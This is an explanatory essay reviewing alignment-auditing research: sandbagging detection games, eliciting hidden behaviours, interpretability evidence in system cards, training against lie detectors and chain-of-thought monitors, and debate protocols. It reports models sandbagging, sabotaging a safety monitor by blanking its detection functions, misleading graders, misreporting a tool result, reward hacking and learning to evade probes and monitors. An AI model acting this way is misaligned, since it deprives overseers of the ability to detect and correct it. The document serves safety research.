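The deception probes did point to Cedar. The team had trained them on true and false statements made under an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character, much like the Apollo probe. Cedar scored high on many of the tests, and later analysis found that its scores fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the team couldn't establish what the probes had learned to detect. Double negatives triggered them in Baobab and Oak, and on tic-tac-toe they gave Cedar higher scores when it played well than when it blundered. So the team largely ignored the probes, which Taylor and colleagues think made its predictions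 somewhat worse.

Fine-tuning was far more convincing. The blue team trained each model it had time for on a single correct solution to a test question. Cedar then improved sharply across the tests, by roughly as much as it had been holding back, and the team went from 25% to 96% confidence that it was doing so. The team also concluded that Maple was not holding back, but it lowered its estimate for Oak to 49%. It therefore finished with two of five models correct, slightly worse than the average from coin flips. The team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the hacking exercises, where Oak would have improved by about 35 percentage points.

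Fine-tuning is still an unreliable detector, because harmless models can improve too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. But if the aim is only to measure what a model can do, it doesn't matter whether the improvement comes from ending sandbagging or from ordinary learning. So Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting to detect it. The most useful method in this game required permission to change the weights but no understanding of them.

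An earlier trial game suggests that behaviour alone can be enough in easier cases. Using only transcripts and prompts, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless models. These sandbaggers had learned from examples written by a model told to underperform, and the harmless models had no decoy habits. Cedar's mistakes were harder to spot because they imitated those of a real, weaker model.

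### Secrets and hidden habits

A model that conceals a fact can be easier to catch because an auditor may be able to elicit the fact. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained some models to give hints about a secret word, some to follow an encoded instruction and some to assume the user's gender. All of the models learned to deny or withhold this information.

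The auditor, a smaller language model, was given the kind of secret to look for, one prompt and reply, and the output of one tool. It had one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the audited model's last step to activations from a middle layer to show which words they make most likely. The auditor generally did better with either of these tools than with the prompt and reply alone.

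A simple black-box method did better. Cywiński and colleagues began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. With this kind of method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The auditor did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

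The white-box tools were at a disadvantage when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it, whereas beginning the answer for the model forces it to retrieve the secret. On ordinary questions, which the model needed the secret to answer, the white-box tools clearly helped in most cases. Activation oracles may since have narrowed the gap.

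Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained one set of models on example conversations and another on documents that described the behaviour.

Because the models often confessed to their behaviours when asked, the researchers trained them not to. One method gave them answers to imitate that didn't reveal the behaviour, and a stronger one also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models taught from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts without this extra training, and about 2% with the stronger method. The researchers made 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging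 confessions.

The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that each model had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

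With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write varied passages, which the model under study continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next best were two similar tools, one that had the model write the user's next message (53.2%) and one that started the model's replies for it (51.6%). These three techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to think of the inputs itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

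The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Gentler | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Gentler | Less than 1 point |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

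An extra tool can lower an agent's success rate by misleading it. One white-box tool steered the model towards honesty, but the steered models often produced false confessions of faults. The agent pursued these, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Black-box tools can also distract an agent. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester, it questioned the model about a third as often as before, and its overall success rate fell slightly.

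White-box tools were most useful when their output gave the agent a topic to ask about. Some models criticised AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. The agent found this behaviour in one such model in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 each, because varied prompts can also reach the right topic by chance.

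Sometimes the agent had the right clue but couldn't interpret it. One model wrote programs that cheated by storing the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same information, so these results partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability. On the hardest models, though, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

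### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary transcripts for surprising behaviour, rather than planting flaws for it to find, and work out the cause by editing the prompt. For example, a model made a mistake in a program that generated random numbers, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. For each edit, the researchers sampled 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour occurred.

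This produced thousands of questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also make five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone, and the result held for two models under study and three families of predictor.

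The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. They almost never indicated that the first had caused the second. In the example above, the autoencoder's description helped Opus recognise the parameter names as the cause, but misleading readings in other cases cancelled out such gains.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of internal access, because anyone who can sample from the model can answer these questions by trying the edit, without reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers mostly use interpretability when no such check is available. They also note that most of the behaviours were simple, and that sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. But they say it is not encouraging that the tools added nothing where researchers could check them.

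### Internal evidence in safety reports

Much of the alignment evidence in developers' safety reports, often called system cards, comes from models' behaviour. For the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, Anthropic used automated agents to test for scheming, self-preservation and similar problems.

An audit based on behaviour can catch a model that makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless models. Given two hours and about 2,100 test transcripts produced by Petri, one researcher classified all five models correctly. In one example of sabotage, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

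Without the researcher, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged most of the incriminating transcripts, but its averages and overall summary obscured them. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to deceive an auditor, and they say that models that recognise when they are being tested are an important case still to try.

Anthropic has used internal evidence in its audits partly to diagnose problems that testers had already noticed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

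In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code execution tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. From the transcript alone, this could be deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported what the descriptions suggested about the earlier calculation.

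Reading a model's internal states has also raised concerns that its text did not. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited them, then added a flag to its program indicating that it had not. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but descriptions of its internal states suggested that it thought the scenario was artificial. If that reading is correct, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence about what it would do in real use.

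Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Steering the model's internal signal for recognising tests also changed the descriptions as expected. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

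Detecting a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is the most promising use of internal access in these audits. A tester who reads only the text can't tell whether the model has such a suspicion. With access to activations, she can also suppress the signal and run the test again. Suppressing it changed safety-relevant behaviour in the earlier experiments on test recognition.

The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, for example, they included a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes and for claims that recur across several tokens, because these are more often true. They can check this only for claims about the text, so they have to assume it also holds for claims about what the model was thinking.

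Karvonen and colleagues are cautious about claims in system cards such as the claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it viewed the bypass as wrong, and they found in their experiment that the tools provide little evidence about causes. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with those of someone who reads only the transcript, which makes it hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

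### How realistic planted flaws are

Planting a flaw in a model can make white-box tools look better than they are. Training on a narrow set of examples changes a small part of the network in ways that researchers can read fairly easily, while a flaw that develops over long training may be more spread out. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues' white-box methods were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, because training had biased the model's activations towards it. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data.

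Black-box tools also benefit from the way test models are trained. In the AuditBench comparison, text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because those models would readily write more text of the same kind. Other models had learned to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had them write a user's message, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the hidden behaviour. A flaw that arose without such training examples would not produce these clues.

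It isn't clear whether the sandbagging game was too hard or too easy. The red team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing and may have had no internal concept of sandbagging for a probe to detect. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning or to a probe, but it might also resist the fine-tuning that unlocked Cedar. The red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, so the game provides little evidence about models that have learned to evade them.

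The games also differ in whether they measure false alarms, which matter in a real audit because the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't show how often it would flag a harmless model. UK AISI's game did include harmless models, and the blue team wrongly flagged all three of them in the first phase.

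Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that arose on their own, but the models weren't hiding them. Researchers would most like to test their tools on flaws that arose on their own and that the model hides. As with lie detectors, they could score such a test only if another method had already found the flaw.

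## What happens when a detector is used in training

The rules of UK AISI's sandbagging game barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors. A developer could do this unintentionally by rewarding a model for passing a detector's check. Suppose a probe catches 90% of a model's lies, and the developer penalises the model for each lie caught until the probe finds no more. The model may have stopped lying, or it may have moved to lies that the probe misses. The 90% figure was measured on lies the model told before this training, so it may not hold for later ones. Hubinger's tech tree puts tools that still work after such training in their own column, and they are the hardest in each row.

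### Measuring, choosing and rewarding

A detector is under the least optimization pressure when a developer only uses it to measure a finished model and doesn't change the model in response. The model can't adapt to the results, so the detector keeps whatever accuracy it has on that model.

She can also use the detector to choose among finished models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott imagines a list of training methods of which only 10% produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer tries one method after another, discards every model that fails and keeps the first that passes. She will need between five and six attempts on average, and the chance that the model she keeps is aligned is

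(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If she penalises the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%. He assumes that any misaligned model that fails is only a small change in weights away from a misaligned model that passes, so training can satisfy the test without fixing the problem. He concedes this is a guess about which path training will take. He compares the situation to a donor who wants to give money to a French speaker. If the donor asks strangers to translate a sentence, those who succeed will mostly speak French, but if she advertises the sentence and the prize beforehand, anyone can look up the answer.

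The pressure depends on how many chances the process has to find a gap in the detector. Choosing among six models gives it six chances. Reinforcement learning may score more than 100,000 answers, and it makes the kinds of answers that score well more common during training.

Choosing among models helps less if the methods on the list tend to succeed or fail together, as one reader of the essay objected. If alignment is so hard that none of them works, the developer will eventually keep a misaligned model that happened to pass. MacDermott also considers a more pessimistic case, in which 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass. Passing the test then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

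A detector kept out of the reward can still affect training by influencing the labels that people give to training examples. UK AISI lists this kind of accidental leakage as an open problem. Similarly, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that when developers penalised models only for bad final answers, the models' chains of thought also came to look safer. This is partly because a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may do the same in its reasoning.

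### The penalised objective

A developer who puts a detector's score in the reward trains the model to maximise something like

J = R(x, y) − λD(x, y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. R is the task reward, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. D is the detector's score, from 0 for no suspicion to 1 for certainty, and λ sets the weight on D. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's answers, so it grows when the model often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

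Suppose an honest answer earns a task reward of 1, a lie earns 2, and λ is 3. A lie that the detector catches then scores −1, and a lie that it misses scores 2. Raising λ to 100 lowers the first score to −98 but leaves the second at 2, so a heavier penalty doesn't stop a missed lie from scoring higher than an honest answer.

The KL term can, if the starting model is honest. The policy that maximises J gives each answer a probability proportional to

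π₀(y|x) · exp((R − λD)/β),

so it multiplies the odds of a missed lie against an honest answer by exp(1/β). If the starting model tells such a lie once in 10,000 answers and is otherwise honest, the best policy with β = 0.2 tells one about 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so about 69% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the best policy, but small changes in β can clearly matter a great deal.

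The formula also doesn't specify how the developer uses the detector's score to train the model. Neel Nanda distinguishes two ways in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. The developer can differentiate through the probe, which produces gradients that show exactly how to change the activations to lower the score. Or she can use the score as a reward, which indicates only which answers did well. Nanda finds the second method less worrying but says he doesn't know how much harder it is to break a probe this way. One commenter suspects the second could be worse, because a model that learns to evade one probe through rewards may evade others too.

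### Preference training with a lie detector

Expert reviewers who can recognise a lie are expensive, so a company might be tempted to use cheaper reviewers and call in an expert only when a lie detector flags a possible lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this arrangement.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. They fitted the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, to 5% of the data. They simulated the reviewers with the rewards used above: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Under this rule, reviewers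 preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

They then trained models on these preferences with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write eight new answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model that has learned the reviewers' preferences, and reinforces the better ones. GRPO therefore lets the model explore. In three of the runs, the results on 100 prompts were:

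| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across the experiments, models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

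The 93% is remarkable because lying at random would have earned less reward than honesty. If a detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward of 1 for honesty whenever t is above a third. At t = 57%, the average was only 0.29. The model must have learned which lies the detector would miss.

Better detectors help partly because they leave fewer examples of successful lies for the reward model to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the exact rewards, it learned more efficiently, and GRPO needed a detector that caught about 75% of lies to produce honest models, up from about 60%. More capable models may also learn from fewer examples and so need better detectors. But detectors also improve with size, and the experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

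The KL term mattered most with a mediocre detector. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, GRPO with β below 0.05 produced undetected lies about 90% of the time, and the lying rate fell towards zero as β rose. When it caught about 90%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models now use ever smaller values of β, so this protection may be missing where it is most needed.

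Several details make the honest runs less reassuring. The original Llama model lied in 22% of answers on this dataset, so 15% is a modest improvement. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with people only 91% of the time, so the difference between 8% and 15% is hard to interpret. The study used a single dataset, and the detector's training and test data contained the same kind of lies. Half the answers in the dataset were lies, far more than a developer would expect in practice.

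In another variant, the researchers used no expert and penalised every answer the detector flagged. This worked about as well as the version with an expert when the detector caught 80–90% of lies. Above that range, the detector could catch more lies only by raising many more false alarms, and the lying rate rose again. The researchers think the false alarms may have taught the reward model how the detector behaves.

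The model that lied 93% of the time also did not evade the detector completely. Nearly all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above honest answers. A developer could still have caught many of the lies by lowering the threshold, though with more false alarms.

### Evasion in the activations

Cundy and Gleave applied their detector to the original model's activations as that model read each answer, so the trained model could evade the detector only through what it wrote. A probe that reads the activations of the model being trained could also fail because training changes those activations.

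In FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026), as summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), researchers rewarded models for writing code that passed tests. Without prompting, the models learned to cheat by writing the expected results into the program, a form of reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developers did not intend). The researchers then penalised the models using deception probes trained on material from other domains.

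Some models became honest, but others kept cheating and evaded the probes in one of two ways. In some, the internal representations shifted so that the probe no longer responded. Others produced text that justified the cheating, and the probe did not flag it. When the KL term and the detector penalty were both strong enough, training produced honest models.

The setting is more realistic than a simulated preference for lies because nobody rewarded deception directly. A larger λ increases the penalty on evasive answers if their scores stay somewhat raised, as they did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, but no value of λ affects a lie with a score of zero. The KL term acts on the model's outputs and doesn't directly stop its activations from changing, so a developer would still want to check whether the probe works on the trained model.

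In the two studies, models were honest when the detector missed few lies, when they explored little, or when a strong KL term kept them close to an honest starting point. In the coding study, the strong KL term was combined with a large penalty. Models often evaded the detector when it missed many lies and they could explore freely under weak constraints.

### The case for keeping detectors out

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", as quoted in Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule that developers should train on a model's outputs and never on the technique they use to find out how the model produced them.

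OpenAI's experiments with chain-of-thought monitoring support the rule. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor reading the chain of thought could catch reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. When they added such a monitor to the reward, the model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports that this concealment can carry over to tasks outside the training set.

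The best argument for the rule is that it preserves a way to check the model. A developer who has trained on behaviour can still look at the chain of thought, and if that is compromised, she can look at the activations. If she has trained on the activations too and the bad behaviour disappears, she may have no way left to find out whether the model is honest or just harder to read.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* puts numbers on the risk. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models (A), weak schemers whose hidden misbehaviour the monitor catches (W), and strong schemers that evade it (S). Suppose their probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. If training against the monitor removes the weak schemers and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, the chance of an aligned model rises to 75%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, to 25%. To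 keep the latter from rising, training must multiply the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by at least

R = 1 + P(W)/P(A) = 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

R has to be larger when the monitor catches different models scheming more often, so a developer who gets more alarms has more reason not to train on them. R is hard to estimate. A developer could train against some monitors and test with others, but a commenter doubts that anyone has enough monitors with unrelated errors.

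A developer can still act on a detector's alarm without using it to penalize the model. For instance, if the detector shows that the model is exploiting a faulty test, the developer can fix the test.

### The case for training on internal evidence

Nanda replies that all alignment training rewards an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Using activations might let developers specify things they can't specify through outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. A rule against training on internals would give up that possibility before anyone had measured how much harm such training does. He also doubts that the rule would protect much yet, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

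His strongest point is that training tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn. If the model can only do well at a task by defeating the detector, the detector has to withstand enormous optimization pressure. If an honest solution earns nearly as much reward, evading the detector only has to be harder to learn than solving the task honestly. That fits the coding experiment, where a model could often earn the reward by solving the problem. It may also explain part of OpenAI's result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* relays a comment in which Josh Levy points out that OpenAI's monitor had access to the reasoning but not the actions, so concealment in the reasoning was an easy way to evade it.

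Using several detectors may close off more of these routes. In an Anthropic experiment described in the same essay, researchers rewarded a model for sabotaging code without triggering a monitor. The model learned to use its reasoning to succeed when the monitor read only the final code, and also when it read both the code and the reasoning, but not when the two monitors were used together. Both monitors read text, so the result may not carry over to probes.

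Supporters of this approach would hold other detectors back for a final check. Nanda expects that a developer who trains against a fixed probe can usually fit a new one afterwards. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) found some evidence for this, as retrained probes often recovered similar accuracy. Nanda worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so during training. This would probably work better as a penalty, but it could leave the model with no representation that a simple probe can read.

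Byrnes accepts the argument against training on internals for today's language models, but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. If the reward could change only a system's desires, and the detector read only its beliefs, training would not directly alter what the detector reads. Language models don't separate the two, and he concedes that even a system that did could stumble on a deceptive plan that escapes the detector and then repeat it.

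*Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to...* sensibly suggests that any developer who proposes training on a detector should explain why the features it relies on will withstand optimisation much better than the misbehaviour she wants to remove. It predicts that hardly any developers can do this. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) presents a more optimistic view, that some methods could remove a lot of misalignment while reducing interpretability only slightly.

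The favourable conditions are hard to meet with current lie detectors. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies of the relevant kind. The Apollo probe's corrected rate of 73.2% is close to the point where GRPO began to produce models that lie, and the probe did much worse on lies that came from training.

A held-back detector is useful only if it can catch what the training detector misses. A second probe fitted to the same labels may miss the same things, while one built from different examples or by another method has a better chance of catching them. A held-back detector also becomes less useful the more it is used. If it flags a model and the developer retrains until it stops, she is using it to select models, and after enough attempts she may find one that passes by luck.

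## How debate works and where it fails

A developer can train or test a lie detector only if someone can say which answers were lies. When an AI system's work is too complex for people to judge, the developer needs another source of reliable judgements. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods of supplying such judgements.

### The game

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes debate as a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice answers a question and Bob challenges her answer. They exchange messages, and the judge's rules turn the exchange into a score between −1 and 1. Alice receives that score and Bob receives its negative. The scores are used as rewards in training, and the players can be two copies of the same model.

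The judge doesn't need to know the answer. The hope is that a false answer has a weak point that Bob can show the judge, while a true answer survives any challenge. If so, Alice will score best by being honest.

Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that debate grew out of an earlier scheme called amplification. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed breaking a hard question into smaller questions, then breaking those down in turn, until a person could answer each one. The tree of questions can be far too large to explore in full. In debate, an opponent steers towards the weakest part of an answer, so the judge has to look at only one branch.

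Suppose Alice claims that a company's 1,024 invoices add up to £312,450, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. Alice first splits her claim in two, saying that the first 512 invoices come to £150,200 and the rest to £162,250. The judge can see that these add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals is wrong. Bob picks the subtotal he disputes, Alice splits it into subtotals for two groups of 256 invoices, and they continue in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single invoice, which the judge reads.

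If Alice's total was wrong and Bob picked a wrong subtotal each round, her figure for the last invoice is wrong and she loses. If all her figures were right, she wins whichever subtotals Bob picks. With a million invoices, this would take only 20 rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces through the function step by step, Bob disputes a step that uses a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

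### What the proofs assume

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, they proved that a judge with limited time can, by judging a debate, settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take an astronomically long time. A judge working alone could settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof.

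The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and can answer every question that comes up, however hard. In the invoice example, Bob has to find the wrong subtotal, which he can do by adding up the invoices, but many problems have no such easy method. The proof also assumes that the judge is right about the small claim at the end.

A dishonest debater can also change her story. Alice might use a word in one sense early on and in another once Bob has chosen a branch. In 2020 Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had been running debate experiments at OpenAI, proposed cross-examination to prevent this. Bob can question a copy of Alice that has not seen the later part of the debate. The copy doesn't know which answer would help Alice later, so her best strategy is to stay consistent. In theory, this lets debate settle questions whose proofs are exponentially long, but it still assumes debaters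 with unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption in 2023 with "doubly efficient" debate, in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the program, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses much of debate's appeal, which was that Alice had to explain only the parts Bob disputed.

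### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes found the most serious known problem with debate in experiments where human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a human judge who didn't know the answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop each one, until she found this one, which she could not fix.

In these debates, the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated, plausible-sounding argument that contained a mistake, but neither debater knew where it was. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

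For example, suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits her claim into subclaims that the number has no factor between 2 and 10, none between 11 and 20, and so on up to 92, which is far enough because any composite number this size has a factor below 93. All the subclaims are true except the one about the range that contains 89, since 8,633 = 89 × 97. Bob can find this factor with a calculator. If the number were hundreds of digits long, neither debater could find a factor in any reasonable time, although both could use the quick test to learn that one exists. Bob would have to choose a subclaim to challenge at random, and it would almost always be true.

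This breaks the 2018 proof, because an honest Bob may now need vastly more computing power than Alice. She can produce the argument with little computation, but to refute it he would have to solve a problem that neither of them can solve. Making both models more capable doesn't remove the difficulty, since there will always be some questions they can't answer.

A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated may also reject long honest ones, because neither debater finds a flaw in either kind. Barnes says she always saw the problem this way. The judge needs a way to accept honest arguments without accepting dishonest ones.

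### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

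Alice's reward in the last round is

a × (t − p),

where p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if false, and a is 1 if Alice said that p was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. She can also say that p is about right, which makes a and her reward zero.

Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

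0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She can't do better by saying it is too high, because she would have to know which subclaim was false. An obfuscated argument works only because she doesn't know this.

Bob can't dismiss every subclaim, either. If he gives a true subclaim a probability of 20%, an honest Alice can pick it, say that his figure is too low and gain 0.8 when the judge agrees.

In earlier rounds the judge does not know what is true, so the rules compare Bob's estimates with one another. A random draw makes each subclaim true or false with the probability Bob gave it. If the results support the main claim much more or less often than Bob's earlier estimate implied, Alice can gain if she predicted the direction of the difference. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw based on Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, which gives her an incentive to choose answers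 he has reason to believe. The possible rewards grow with each round, so Bob loses more if he is caught late in the debate than he gained by lying earlier.

### Stable arguments

Bob can also use his defence against obfuscation to defeat honest arguments. Suppose Alice is honest and her conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. Bob can again give each subclaim a probability of 90% and maintain that exactly one is false. These figures are consistent with a probability of zero for the main claim. Bob is completely wrong about the main claim, but Alice can expose an error of only 10 percentage points on any single subclaim.

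Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates the original requirement with a case where Bob assigns each subclaim a 90% probability and should then assign the main claim, say, 95%. Alice would have to offer several pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, much as a scientist might check that a result still holds when any one study is left out.

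In March 2026, Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the paper had a flaw, that a revision was coming and that the problem was "still unsolved". In June he told 80,000 Hours that there was no good solution. The revised paper came out in July.

The revised proof handles linked doubts. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three pieces of evidence are true, and Bob gives each piece a 10% chance of being false. If these chances are independent, the conclusion fails only 2.8% of the time. But Bob can claim that the pieces fail in pairs, with a 5% chance for each of the three pairs. Each piece belongs to two pairs, so it still has a 10% chance of being false, but the conclusion now fails 15% of the time. If Bob says that the evidence is either all true or all false, adding more of it can't reduce his doubt about the conclusion below 10%. An argument therefore can't guarantee the improvement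 from 90% to 95% unless something rules out linked doubts.

The revised paper's appendix measures stability by ρ, the largest factor by which doubts can grow from the subclaims to the main claim. For the two-out-of-three argument, ρ is 1.5, but it would be 3 if all three pieces were necessary. It is at least 1 for any argument that false subclaims could overturn.

With d levels of subclaims, the appendix proves that an honest Alice who knows the answers can secure an average reward of

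1 / ρ^(d+1).

If Alice answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average reward to 80% of that amount, plus an error that he can shrink by using more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, and this central result still holds after the revision. An honest Alice can lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but the limit on a dishonest Alice holds even then, so she can't get more by making an unstable argument.

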